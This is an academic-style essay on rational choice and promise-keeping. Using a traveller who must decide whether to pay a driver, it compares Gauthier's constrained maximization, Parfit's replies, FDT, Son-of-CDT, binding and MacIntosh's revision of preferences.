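| | The traveller at his door | The fatal threat | The fatal threat, where the disposition once saved Parfit's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(A)** | Pay | Ignore it and die | Ignore it and die |
| **(B)** | Pay | Give up the coconut | Ignore it and die |
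| **(C)** | Refuse | Give up the coconut | Give up the coconut |

None of these rules has him both pay the driver and give up the coconut in every case. Parfit acknowledges that moving from (A) to (B) does little harm to Gauthier's defence of promising, because most trustworthy people can still say that they have gained from being trustworthy. But (B) defends the promise-keeper by pointing to past benefits, and these seem a poor reason to die rather than give up a coconut.

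### Madness, and a theory that recommends its rival

In Parfit's robbery case, a man takes a drug so that threats no longer work on him. While it lasts, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. His madness benefits him, since the robber sees that threats are useless and will soon leave. Parfit thinks the man was rational to take the drug but acts irrationally under its influence.

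Gauthier objected that the crazy acts are what convince the robber, so they benefit the man and are rational on any theory. Parfit replies by supposing that the robber has watched the man take the drug and knows its effects, so the beatings and burnings do no good. On Gauthier's view, an act is rational whenever it expresses an advantageous disposition, so these acts are still rational as long as they do no more harm than the madness does good. Parfit remarks that even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims, whereas on Gauthier's view a rational agent could be trying to frustrate them.

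Gauthier accepted that the man's madness was the rational disposition in the situation and that the acts it produced were rational. One could instead answer that Gauthier's theory was about ways of choosing, and that drug-induced madness is hardly a disposition to *choose*. A trustworthy traveller, by contrast, understands what he is doing and why. Gauthier also suggested that he and Parfit both used "rationality" as a technical term. Parfit denies this. He was asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense, and a theory that only redefined the word would be trivial.

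Gauthier also argued more directly from the standard self-interest theory, which says that an act is rational if its expected results are best for the agent. He argued that we would do better if we believed his theory instead. The standard theory therefore implies that it is rational to switch, and he concluded that his theory was the true one.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected to this argument in a letter to Parfit. The two theories contradict each other, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it recommends. Either way, the argument can't show that Gauthier's theory is true.

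Gauthier later stopped assuming the standard theory and argued only that accepting his view would be better for us. Parfit replies that this benefit gives us a practical reason to accept the view but no evidence that it is true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for their beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the rewarded beliefs could be false. If the demon rewarded us for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, we might do well to believe it, but the belief would still be false. Parfit concludes that Gauthier has shown at most that the rationality of moral conduct is a useful illusion.

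The traveller still has a reason to change, because even a false belief is worth 90 to him if it gets him home. The standard theory already advises him to become trustworthy if he can. Whether Gauthier's theory is true would matter in practice only if he could not become disposed to pay while believing that paying was irrational. Parfit finds this fairly plausible for trustworthiness. Someone who thought it irrational to keep a promise that would leave them worse off might need hypnosis or drugs to become disposed to keep it, whereas someone who thought it rational could perhaps just decide to keep it.

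Parfit concludes that it can be in our interests to have a disposition, and rational to cause ourselves to have it, but irrational to act on it. Gauthier found it unwelcome that, on the self-interest theory, being rational can be a curse. Parfit does not think this counts against the theory. In his view, if someone rewards irrationality, a rational person may do worse than an irrational one, and a good theory should admit this.

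### Lewis and Gauthier on deterrence

Gauthier had defended a similar position against David Lewis in a debate about nuclear deterrence. Suppose that a country can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliating after an attack would be pointless and suicidal. Lewis and Gauthier agreed that it could be rational to form the intention. Gauthier inferred that it would then be rational to retaliate if deterrence failed, but Lewis rejected the inference.

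Gauthier answered that a rational policy cannot require irrational acts. To call an act irrational is to say that nobody should perform it, and someone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently say this about the acts it requires. He also thought that a leader who believed retaliation was irrational could not intend it.

Parfit sides with Lewis. The success of a deterrent policy does not depend on retaliation, since a successful policy never leads to any. He recognizes that promises are different, because a trustworthy person must expect to keep them. But he thinks that even then the policy needs only the disposition. The driver stopped because of the traveller's disposition at midnight, and the later payment is an unwelcome side-effect. We can accept that the situation should be one in which the traveller pays, and still call paying irrational. Parfit responds to Gauthier's further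 claim about the leader by asking how anyone could persuade himself that pointless suicide was rational merely because it would be useful to think so.

Parfit's description of the payment as a side-effect is right about causes. Nothing that happens at the door can affect the driver's decision. But a driver who reads people well stops only for travellers who will in fact pay, so a traveller cannot count on having the useful disposition without the costly act. For Parfit, this shows only that he must accept the cost when he acquires the disposition. (Functional decision theory rejects the exclusive focus on causes.)

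Gauthier eventually stopped defending the retaliator. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he separated threats from assurances, which include promises. Murray quotes him as arguing that if the losses from carrying out a threat make doing so irrational, it was irrational to make the threat sincerely. A traveller who promises to pay and does so ends up with 90 instead of the 0 he would have had without the promise, whereas a leader who threatens and then retaliates ends up worse off than if he had never made the threat. Gauthier could therefore support keeping the promise without supporting the retaliation.

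This meets the objection better than his earlier position did, but it makes the traveller slightly less reliable. Suppose the traveller learns at his door that another car was a few minutes behind and would have taken him home for free. The lift was worth perhaps 5 to him, so paying 10 would leave him worse off than if he had made no promise. On this test, he no longer has a reason to pay. A driver who understood the test would have to consider how her passengers might later judge the whole bargain.

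Murray thinks that Gauthier dismisses threats too quickly. Someone who can't rationally carry out a threat may still profit by bluffing gullible people, and he may do better still if he can change his disposition. Murray imagines a pill that compels whoever takes it to carry out his threats. Someone who publicizes that he has taken it will seldom have to act, because nobody will dare to call his bluff. His intended victims could protect themselves by first taking a pill that compels them to call every bluff, and a further pill might make threateners ignore such people. Murray concludes that biology and psychology probably limit this escalation among humans. His example is a problem for anyone who thinks that an advantageous disposition makes the resulting acts rational, because a change of disposition could help an agent extort ransom as well as win trust.

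### Why not drop the disposition?

MacIntosh objects that the reasoning that supports becoming a constrained maximizer later supports ceasing to be one. The agents first form their dispositions, then inspect each other's, and then act. Before the inspection, being a constrained maximizer can cause the other person to cooperate, but after the other person has acted, it can only cause the agent to pass up a gain.

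MacIntosh argues that this undermines Gauthier's own standard of rationality. If an act is rational when it expresses the disposition that it is advantageous to adopt, then at his door the traveller should adopt a selfish disposition and act on it. Even if the disposition he adopted at midnight also meets the standard, the two dispositions now require incompatible acts, and MacIntosh sees no reason to prefer the older one. The newer one reflects the fact that he is already home. Other agents can foresee all this, so they have no reason to cooperate with someone merely because he is currently a constrained maximizer.

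MacIntosh tries several repairs on Gauthier's behalf and thinks they all fail in the same way. Each judges a commitment by whether the agent benefits from making it, and a later commitment can always bring a greater benefit. On one repair, the rational disposition is the one that does best overall. But "overall" means from now on, and the best disposition from now on changes once the partner has acted. On another, a commitment binds if the agent had to make it to get some earlier benefit. But the traveller can now get another benefit, the 10 in his pocket, by committing himself to refuse.

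The agent could prevent this by making his disposition irrevocable. Others could then rely on it, and it would be rational to acquire. But MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues that the disposition would only cause him to cooperate, without making his cooperation rational. MacIntosh compares it to a hypnotic compulsion or a strong habit that takes over regardless of what its owner wants at the time. The traveller would reach for his wallet at the door even though he would prefer not to.

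The driver need not mind. She wants her 10, and she may even prefer a passenger who can't help paying to one who has to be persuaded by an argument. So the irrevocable disposition answers the question about trust perfectly well. It fails to give Gauthier what he wanted, which was free and rational compliance. MacIntosh finds him describing constrained maximization both as a restraint on pursuing one's own utility and as the source of voluntary cooperation. MacIntosh argues that these don't fit together, since an act either expresses the agent's preferences at the time or it doesn't. (His own remedy is to change the preferences.)

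Gauthier wrote that a person disposed to keep her promises is "not able, given her disposition" to take advantage of Hume's exceptions. This suggests another defence, that we can't call her irrational for not doing the impossible. MacIntosh raises this point and answers that the fault lies in Gauthier's principle, which requires an agent to adopt a disposition he can't revoke and later to revoke it. Parfit thinks that when only our own desires and dispositions stop us from doing something, we could have done it in the sense that matters to rationality. If he were so set on ignoring threats that he could not bring himself to hand over the coconut, that might excuse him from some criticism, but it would not make his fatal refusal rational.

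### Resolutions and plans

A person who has decided to keep a promise remembers deciding, and that seems to be enough for him to keep it, usually without feeling that a mechanism is controlling him. Several philosophers have tried to explain how it could be rational to act on a past decision.

In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009, first printed in 1988), McClennen discusses Gauthier's claim that it can be rational to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximizing one's own utility. McClennen calls his own account resolute choice. A resolute agent settles on a plan and, when he reaches a step he would otherwise rather skip, takes it because it is part of the plan. McClennen contrasts him with a sophisticated agent, who predicts what he will want at each later point and adopts only plans he expects to follow. The traveller in the desert who works backwards from his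 arrival is sophisticated and gets 0, while a resolute traveller with the same preferences about money and rescue gets 90.

This has an advantage over an irrevocable disposition, because the resolute traveller pays knowingly and for a reason he accepts. He can also say that his plan has served the preferences that tempt him to abandon it. MacIntosh asks whether they still tempt him. If the resolution has given him a new preference for carrying out his plan that outweighs the 10, he is maximizing after all, and his values have changed. If it hasn't, he is acting against what he most prefers at that moment, and he needs some reason not to form a better plan on the doorstep. MacIntosh thinks the traveller's values have changed, and says that his own proposal can be read as a defence of McClennen's.

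Joe Mintoff, in *Rational Cooperation, Intention, and Reconsideration* (1997), asks when it is rational to reconsider an intention. If an intention settles what to do, the agent needs a reason to reopen the question. The traveller seems to have no such reason, since he expected both to arrive safely and to prefer keeping his money once he had. Intentions would be of little use to someone who revised them whenever he reached a moment he had already planned for. This approach also distinguishes the traveller from Parfit on the island, who has a good reason to think again because he did not expect anyone to threaten a known threat-ignorer.

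MacIntosh had already denied that an agent needs new information to reconsider. He points out that both parties know the same facts before and after the partner acts. In his view, the effect of having the disposition changes, and a rational agent responds to such changes even when he has foreseen them. So the dispute is over whether the arrival of a foreseen temptation is itself a reason to reconsider. Most people benefit from not reconsidering, since deliberation takes effort and they often do it badly under temptation. These benefits are of little use to an ideal causal agent, who can compare 100 with 90 without effort or error. Even if he had no reason to reconsider, no rule in CDT forbids it, and once he makes the comparison he will refuse to pay. An agent who declines to make it for the sake of his earlier intention has already adopted a different decision theory.

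In a 2013 article in *Ethics*, his last major statement, Gauthier moved further from his original argument by replacing constrained maximization with what he called Pareto optimization. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no one could do better without someone else doing worse. The traveller and the driver reach such an outcome if she takes him home and he pays, but not if she leaves him in the desert, which is worse for both. On the new view, rational agents each do their part in an outcome of this kind, on fair terms, when they expect the same of one another. The rule's authority no longer depends on its being the most profitable one to adopt, so the traveller can't overturn it at his door by showing that another rule has become more profitable. But Gauthier's original argument was supposed to start with an agent who cares only about his own gain and lead him to morality by his own standards.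 If that agent asks why he should accept Pareto optimization, Gauthier can no longer answer simply that it maximizes the agent's utility.

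## What decision theory would a causal agent install in itself?

Gauthier wanted a rule under which the traveller would pay at his door and be rational to do so. Functional decision theory (FDT), developed later by Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the same aim, and they name Gauthier among the writers who had similar ideas. Gauthier judged an act by the disposition behind it, whereas FDT judges an act by its results, as CDT does, but treats the driver's decision in the desert as varying with the traveller's choice at the door.

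A causal agent who could rewrite his own decision rule would install one under which he pays some drivers and cheats others. This rule differs from FDT, which one might expect him to install.

### Two calculators

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say the calculators *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If that function had a different output, both displays would be different.

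Causal dependence is a special case of this. A scribe who copies the display of a calculator in Paris would have written something else if the display had been different. Things that match only by coincidence don't depend on each other in this sense. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

An agent's way of deciding is also a function, since it takes his beliefs and aims and returns an act. Anyone who predicts him by working through his reasoning computes that function too, or something close to it. Under FDT, he chooses as if he were determining the function's output wherever someone computes it, including in other people's predictions, rather than only his own act, as under CDT.

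The difference shows up in a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason identically. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's, so each gets $1,000. An FDT agent reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does, so she cooperates and each gets $1,000,000.

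An evidential agent would also cooperate, because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin cooperates too. FDT and evidential decision theory disagree when an act is evidence of something that doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that he has the lesion, but an FDT agent smokes because whether he has the lesion doesn't depend on his reasoning.

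They write the two rules as follows.

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

FDT: choose the act a with the highest E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

E is the expected value, V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is his beliefs, and G is a diagram of what depends on what. The operator "do" sets one variable and recalculates everything that depends on it in G. CDT sets the agent's act and includes only cases in which he has observed x. FDT sets the output of his procedure for the input x and also includes cases in which he never observes x.

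### FDT at the door

For the traveller, x is the fact that he is home. A causal agent takes the lift as given and refuses to pay, but an FDT agent reasons differently.

1. He asks what would follow if his procedure returned "pay" for a traveller who has got home.
2. In the desert, he had worked out what he would do at the door, and his face showed the driver the answer. Her decision therefore depended on the same output.
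3. With a driver who is right 99% of the time, he can therefore expect 89.1 if the output is "pay" and 1 if it is "refuse".
4. He pays.

He could have done this calculation in the desert. Unlike CDT, FDT has him still rely on it at the door, even though he knows he is home. He shouldn't use that knowledge to justify keeping the money, because if his procedure returned "refuse", he would probably not be home.

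Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave as though you had. Lewis and Parfit rejected much the same inference when Gauthier made it about deterrence, and could reject it here too. But FDT avoids MacIntosh's objection that a profitable disposition stops being profitable once the other party has acted. An FDT traveller has no old disposition to drop, because he redoes the calculation at the door and gets the same answer as at midnight.

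His answer depends on how the driver reads him. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. She isn't computing anyone's decision. On the most natural reading of FDT, her guess is a mere correlation, and the theory recommends the same act as CDT. By the same reasoning, an FDT traveller would not pay a driver who had stopped because she liked his accent. (Whether he would pay one who had judged him by his values is a harder question.)

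### Monday's driver and Wednesday's driver

Now take a traveller who follows CDT and can rewrite his decision rule once. He needs two lifts, from two different drivers.

- On Monday, the first driver reads his face and decides whether to collect him on Thursday. She keeps her decision to herself.
- On Tuesday, he rewrites his decision rule.
- On Wednesday, the second driver reads his face and decides whether to collect him on Friday.

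Each lift has the same value and price as before. Both drivers are 99% accurate, they never talk to each other, and he won't meet either again.

On Tuesday he is still a causal agent, so he chooses the new rule by what installing it will cause. Installing a rule of paying the second driver will change what she sees in his face on Wednesday, which raises the chance that she collects him from 1% to 99%. He can then expect 89.1 from her instead of 1.

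The first driver has already decided whether to collect him. Let p be the probability that she decided to do so. A rule of paying her gives him 90p, and a rule of refusing gives him 100p. Refusing is better whatever p is, just as taking both boxes is better for a causal agent whatever the opaque box contains.

| | First driver (read him on Monday) | Second driver (reads him on Wednesday) |
|---|---|---|
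| **New rule pays her** | 90p | 89.1 |
| **New rule refuses** | 100p | 1 |
| **What he installs** | Refuse | Pay |

If the first driver can also foresee that he will rewrite his rule, she expects him to refuse, and p is only 0.01. He can then expect 1 from the first trip and 89.1 from the second, for a total of 90.1. A causal agent who never rewrote his rule could expect a total of 2, and an agent who had followed FDT since before Monday could expect 89.1 from each driver, or 178.2.

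Decision theorists on the internet call the rule he installs Son-of-CDT. Oesterheld gives the clearest account of it in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. At time t, a causal agent can adopt one general rule instead of making a separate commitment for every situation he might face. The rule is to do, in any later situation, whatever he would have committed himself at t to do in that situation. It also applies when he is later tempted to rewrite the rule, so on Friday he pays the second driver and does not look for a better rule when he reaches his doorstep.

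Son-of-CDT and FDT treat the first driver differently. An FDT agent pays her because her decision depended on the output of his procedure. But on Tuesday, installing FDT would seem to the causal agent like installing Son-of-CDT and also giving a present of 10 to someone whose decision he can no longer affect.

The days matter only because they determine what the rewriting can affect. If the second driver relied on a film of his face from Monday, nothing he did on Tuesday could change her decision, so he would install a rule that refused her too. In a similar example from Oesterheld, twenty players each choose between giving every other player $2,000 and taking $5,000 for themselves. A causal agent who cares only about his own money learns that a powerful being will copy him tonight and that the copies will be the other nineteen players. He would use today to commit himself to giving, by hypnosis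 if necessary, because the copies will inherit the commitment and he will get $38,000 instead of $5,000. If the being had copied him last night, he would take the $5,000, and so would the copies.

### Does the gap matter?

Someone who understood the agent before Tuesday may be able to exploit him afterwards. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Suppose that on Monday a rival simulates the causal agent, who will be the proposer, and works out which rule the agent will install. If an agent following that rule would offer $9.99 to an opponent who rejects anything less, the rival commits himself to rejecting anything less.

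On Tuesday, the agent would like to install a rule of never giving away more than half. But he can't change his rival's policy, and under that policy he would get nothing by refusing and a cent by giving in. He therefore installs a rule of giving in, as the rival predicted. An FDT agent would treat the rival's policy as depending on his own response, so he would refuse. A rival who foresaw this would have no reason to make the demand.

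The trick works only if the rival has a detailed model of the earlier agent and knows that the agent he now faces is its successor. An agent who could conceal his past would be much harder to exploit. Few people are vulnerable to such a rival, but a program might be if someone had kept a copy of an earlier version.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think the gap matters in principle. They expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, but CDT advises an agent to stop using it for future dilemmas and keep using it for those already under way. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and think the inconsistency over time is rational. Parfit would at least have agreed that a theory can advise people to abandon it without being false.

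Elias Schmied takes the gap to be negligible in practice. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), he proposed that supporters of FDT stop presenting it as a theory of rational choice. (LessWrong is the web forum where much of the work on theories like FDT appears.) He recommends making a single "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Someone who has made it pays the driver, perhaps while complaining that paying is irrational. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

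Schmied claims that the great commitment leads to the same acts as FDT. For a causal agent, this is true only if nobody predicted him before he made the commitment, since he has no reason to include Monday's driver in it. Schmied answers that nobody has modelled a human closely enough for the difference to matter. This seems right about humans, and drivers who read faces are certainly not precise enough to tell a follower of FDT from someone who made the great commitment last year. Schmied also calls the commitment tautologically good, which is too strong, because whether a commitment benefits the agent depends on whom the agent later meets. Schmied doesn't think the reframing ultimately succeeds, and offers it mainly as a way for the two camps to agree about what to do.

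### Binding, and judging acts and dispositions separately

Philosophers call such commitments *binding*. An agent binds himself when he turns his future self into something like an automaton that will carry out his plan. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that ideally rational agents need this capacity, and Wolfgang Schwarz has some sympathy with them. Schwarz writes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent who binds himself before the prediction will end up taking one box, but he will be blindly carrying out his plan rather than *deciding* to take it.

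Christopher Meacham's "Binding and Its Consequences" (2010) is more sceptical. Schwarz reports that Meacham compared the demand for binding to a demand that rational agents be able to randomize, and thought the latter clearly mistaken. Meacham also considered cohesive expected utility theory, a rule that makes binding unnecessary. In Schmied's paraphrase, it recommends doing what you would have bound yourself to do. A traveller who follows this rule pays, and the rule counts paying as rational. It therefore replaces the causal verdict on acts, and both Schwarz and Schmied class it with FDT.

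MacAskill prefers to keep the causal verdict on acts and to assess dispositions separately. He calls this view global causal decision theory. The right act, character or rule is the one with the highest expected utility, and the same test applies to anything else one might evaluate. The traveller's payment is then the wrong act but comes from the right disposition. MacAskill denies that this amounts to "rational irrationality", because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

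This is close to Parfit's position. Like Son-of-CDT, it implies that a causal agent on Tuesday should become someone who pays Wednesday's driver but not Monday's.

Schmied objects that global CDT fails in situations the agent did not foresee when forming its dispositions. His example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. She asks you for $100 if it lands tails, and gives you $10,000 if it lands heads and she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But if you first hear of the game after the coin has landed tails, no disposition you acquire then can win you anything. A defender of global CDT can accept this and refuse to pay.

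### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case in which it recommends burning to death. You are the last person in the universe, and your life is happy. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

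FDT recommends Left. If your procedure returned "Left", the simulation would too, so the box would almost certainly be empty and you would save $100. MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, according to which an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome.

Abram Demski, who favours a related theory called updateless decision theory, replied under MacAskill's post that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the prediction. Whoever describes a decision problem should be able to say how agents get into it, and we can then ask how each policy does over all the situations that might result. By this standard, taking Left brings a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning, and taking Right almost certainly costs $100. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars, and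 people run risks far greater than 1 in 10²⁴ to save $100.

Another commenter noticed that the case is ambiguous about what the simulated person saw. If he saw an empty Left box, he would have taken it, so a real person who sees a bomb knows that this is the predictor's one mistake. Updateless decision theory then recommends Right, as everyone else does. The two sides disagree only if the simulated person also saw a bomb.

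Demski's argument explains why one might want to be disposed to take Left, and a driver might welcome a passenger with that disposition. But the argument is much less persuasive to someone looking at the bomb, since the other possible situations did not come about. The traveller at his door is in the same position. He is certain what each act will bring, so paying violates Guaranteed Payoffs too. Anyone who thinks it is rational for him to pay, even if he cares only about the rescue and the money, has to give up the principle, and the bomb shows how much harm could come from following a rule that violates it.

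### The reluctant father

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a published version of Schwarz's referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, describes a case called Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born. FDT therefore recommends having them, and he ends up much worse off than a causal agent in his place.

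Someone who judges policies as Demski does could reply that the man gets what he most wants, since a line of fathers who all refused would soon have ended. But the son's disposition in Schwarz's case has no influence on his father, so an engineer building only the son would not want him to have children. In the desert, the driver responds to the traveller's own disposition, and an engineer building only the traveller would want him to pay. FDT gives the link between son and father the same weight as the link between traveller and driver, but a causal agent looking for a rule that would earn him trust needs only the second.

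### Supposing the impossible

An FDT agent has to consider what would happen if his decision function had a different output. But the function is mathematical, so its output could not have been different, just as 6288 and 1048 could not have added up to anything other than 7336. Philosophers call such a supposition counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from counterpossible suppositions, and call this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT.

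Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions to derive contradictions. If we reason the same way, anything follows from the supposition that FDT returned a different answer. The traveller could infer both that the driver would have stopped and that she would have driven away. His probabilities would also be incoherent, because the arithmetic he was still certain of would rule out the supposition. MacAskill adds that a world with different arithmetic would presumably have different laws of nature and might contain nothing worth wanting.

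Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. An FDT agent also has a narrower task, since he only needs to know how other people's predictions would differ if his answer were different. People do this fairly well, as when a traveller sees that the driver would have left him behind if he had been going to cheat her.

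The agent can see this without supposing anything mathematically impossible, however. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that he is the kind of person who chooses a certain act in this situation. Such people exist, so the supposition is an ordinary one, and in the desert case it gives the same answer as FDT. It would not cover the man whose father followed FDT, which many readers will consider an advantage.

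MacAskill raises a further problem about which function an agent computes. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same in both places, but the same function if it has the opposite meaning there. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is correct. If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor has run the agent's procedure, and FDT gives no definite advice. This is a serious gap in a theory of rational choice, but it matters less to a driver, who wants to know whether her passenger will pay, however his procedure is described.

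### Doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that FDT agents get more of what they want. Even a causal decision theorist, they argue, should therefore be glad to hear that his daughter had adopted FDT. They think it would be odd if the correct theory of rationality were one that you would hide from people you love.

Schwarz replies that which agent does better depends on what we compare. Of two travellers already at their doors, the one who follows CDT ends up 10 richer. The FDT agent does better only if we also count how often each agent reaches the door. Schwarz accepts that this is reasonable to count when it results from the agent's own disposition. We are then asking which rule an engineer should build into an agent to give it the best life overall. But the answer depends on the agent's surroundings, since an engineer would not want to build an FDT agent for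 a world that punished FDT agents.

He later made the point with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon predicts what you would do in Newcomb's problem and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if you would take *both* boxes there. You can now take either the opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Everyone takes both, so agents who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem get $1,001,000, while those who would take one, including FDT agents, get $1,000.

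Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory is superior only in fair problems. A problem is fair if it responds only to what agents do, or would do, in that problem, and unfair if it rewards or punishes them for their decision procedure itself. Newcomb's Revenge isn't fair by this definition because the demon responds to behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz can't see why it is any less fair than the original Newcomb problem, and MacAskill observes that Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't define the class of fair problems precisely.

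A commenter on Schwarz's post gave a more practical answer: people constantly decide whether to give someone money, access or power based on what they think of his character, and hardly anyone sets out to reward those who would betray them. If that is right, an agent who expects to meet many drivers and few demons has good reason to prefer FDT to CDT, even if he can't show that FDT is the correct theory of rational choice. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better with FDT in a world like ours, but if he were designing an agent, he would build a causal one and make it care about other people.

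## Can it become trustworthy by changing its values?

If the traveller comes to care about keeping his word, he can pay when he reaches his door and still follow causal decision theory. Economists often model moral dispositions as part of what a person wants. As Rabin explains, they add concern for other people's well-being to a person's utility function. In the traveller's case, they would add concern for keeping his word.

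### What it costs to break a promise

Let h be the utility that the traveller loses by breaking a promise. At the door, his options are worth

- paying: 100 − 10 = 90
- refusing: 100 − h

He pays whenever h, the utility he loses by refusing, is greater than C, the cost of keeping the promise. Here C is 10, so if h is 15, paying is worth 90 and refusing is worth 85. Stalnaker's formula can count this loss because it uses the utility of doing an act in a given state.

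The earlier example modelled honesty as a reward of 15 for keeping one's word. This gives the same result at the door as a penalty for breaking it, but it would also lead a man to promise a stranger 10 in return for nothing, since he would come out 5 ahead by keeping the promise. A penalty gives him no reason to make such pointless promises.

The size of h matters as well. A traveller with an h of 15 keeps promises that cost him less than 15 and breaks the rest, so a driver needs to know how honest he is. This limit also protects him from the driver who would demand 95 from a man who kept every promise, because if she can see that h is 15, she knows he wouldn't pay it. But if the journey costs her 30, she will leave him in the desert, even though he would rather pay her 40 than stay there.

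### Is it enough to care about other people?

Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about others, and describes how changed values could help in two standard problems. In one, the police have arrested a woman and her clone. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish causal agent confesses. If she cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she wants the lowest total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case. Silence is never worse than confessing for her, and it is better if her clone stays silent too.

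Schwarz's other example is a man who could be blackmailed over a secret. If he would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit to her, refusing to pay becomes rational, and a blackmailer who knows this has no reason to threaten him. Schwarz uses these cases to answer the suggestion that evolution should have favoured agents who choose "irrationally". He argues that it could instead have favoured causal agents with pride and concern for others.

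Concern for others does less to make the traveller trustworthy. Paying costs him 10 and gives the driver 10, so if he cares about her gain as much as his own, he is indifferent between paying and refusing. He pays only if he cares about her more than about himself, or if the money is worth more to her than to him. Concern for others works better for Hume's farmer, because he gives up little by helping for a day and saves his neighbour's harvest. With the earlier payoffs, where giving up 10 brings the other person 100, he helps if he gives his neighbour's gain more than a tenth of the weight he gives his own.

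A benevolent traveller might also get home and decide that a beggar needs the 10 more than the driver does. The driver wants a passenger who cares about paying *her* because he promised to.

### MacIntosh's revision of preferences

MacIntosh goes further and argues that an agent in the traveller's position is rationally required to change his preferences. He proposes that a set of preferences P is rational only if there is no other set P* such that having P* would do more to satisfy P. An act is then rational if it maximizes on the rational preferences the agent has when he acts.

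1. At midnight, the traveller wants a free lift most, then a paid lift, then no lift.
2. While he has these preferences, nobody will stop for him. If he preferred paying to breaking his word, he would get the paid lift.
3. His present preferences therefore fail the test, and he adopts the new ones.
4. At his door, paying is what he most wants to do, so he pays.

MacIntosh's traveller maximizes the satisfaction of his old preferences when he changes them and of his new ones when he pays, so he never acts against what he most wants at the time. Gauthier's constrained maximizer, by contrast, has to pay while still preferring to keep the money.

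MacIntosh rejects the option of changing an agent's principle of choice while leaving his preferences alone. In his view, an agent has a conclusive reason for an act only if he prefers it for its own sake or expects it to bring about something he prefers. A traveller who paid because of a new principle, while still most wanting to keep his money, would have neither reason. A supporter of FDT would deny that these are the only possible reasons. But someone who already accepts CDT can follow MacIntosh's advice without changing his beliefs about rational choice.

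MacIntosh denies that a traveller who can revise his preferences should simply learn to love the desert, even though this would make him delighted to stay there. He argues that utility only measures how much a rational agent wants various outcomes, and isn't a substance the agent tries to collect. At midnight the traveller wants to get home, and loving the desert wouldn't get him there.

### Conditional preferences

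MacIntosh shows that in a prisoner's dilemma where the players choose in secret, ranking mutual cooperation above exploiting the other isn't enough to ensure that they cooperate. Suppose a player values mutual cooperation at 40, exploiting the other at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being the victim at 10. If he thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25, and defecting is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25, so his new preferences don't favour either choice. The same preferences are enough for the traveller, because the driver has already done her part when he chooses.

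For secret choices, MacIntosh recommends the following preferences, from strongest to weakest:

1. to defect against anyone who has defected or probably will, and against people who always cooperate or always defect
2. that both players cooperate
3. to cooperate with anyone who chooses as if (1) and (2) were their own first two preferences, unless that person has defected or probably will
4. to exploit such a person
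5. to cooperate while the other defects

Two players with these preferences both cooperate. Neither has a reason to defect under (1), and cooperating satisfies (3), while defecting could achieve at most (4).

MacIntosh had to avoid defining the preferences circularly. If each player preferred to cooperate only if the other preferred to cooperate, neither would have a definite preference. His list avoids this because (3) refers to the other player's first two preferences, which don't refer back to (3). Neither player has to wait for the other to change, because a player with the new preferences still defects against anyone who hasn't changed. When he cooperates, it is because of what the other player prefers, so he doesn't first need to know what the other will do.

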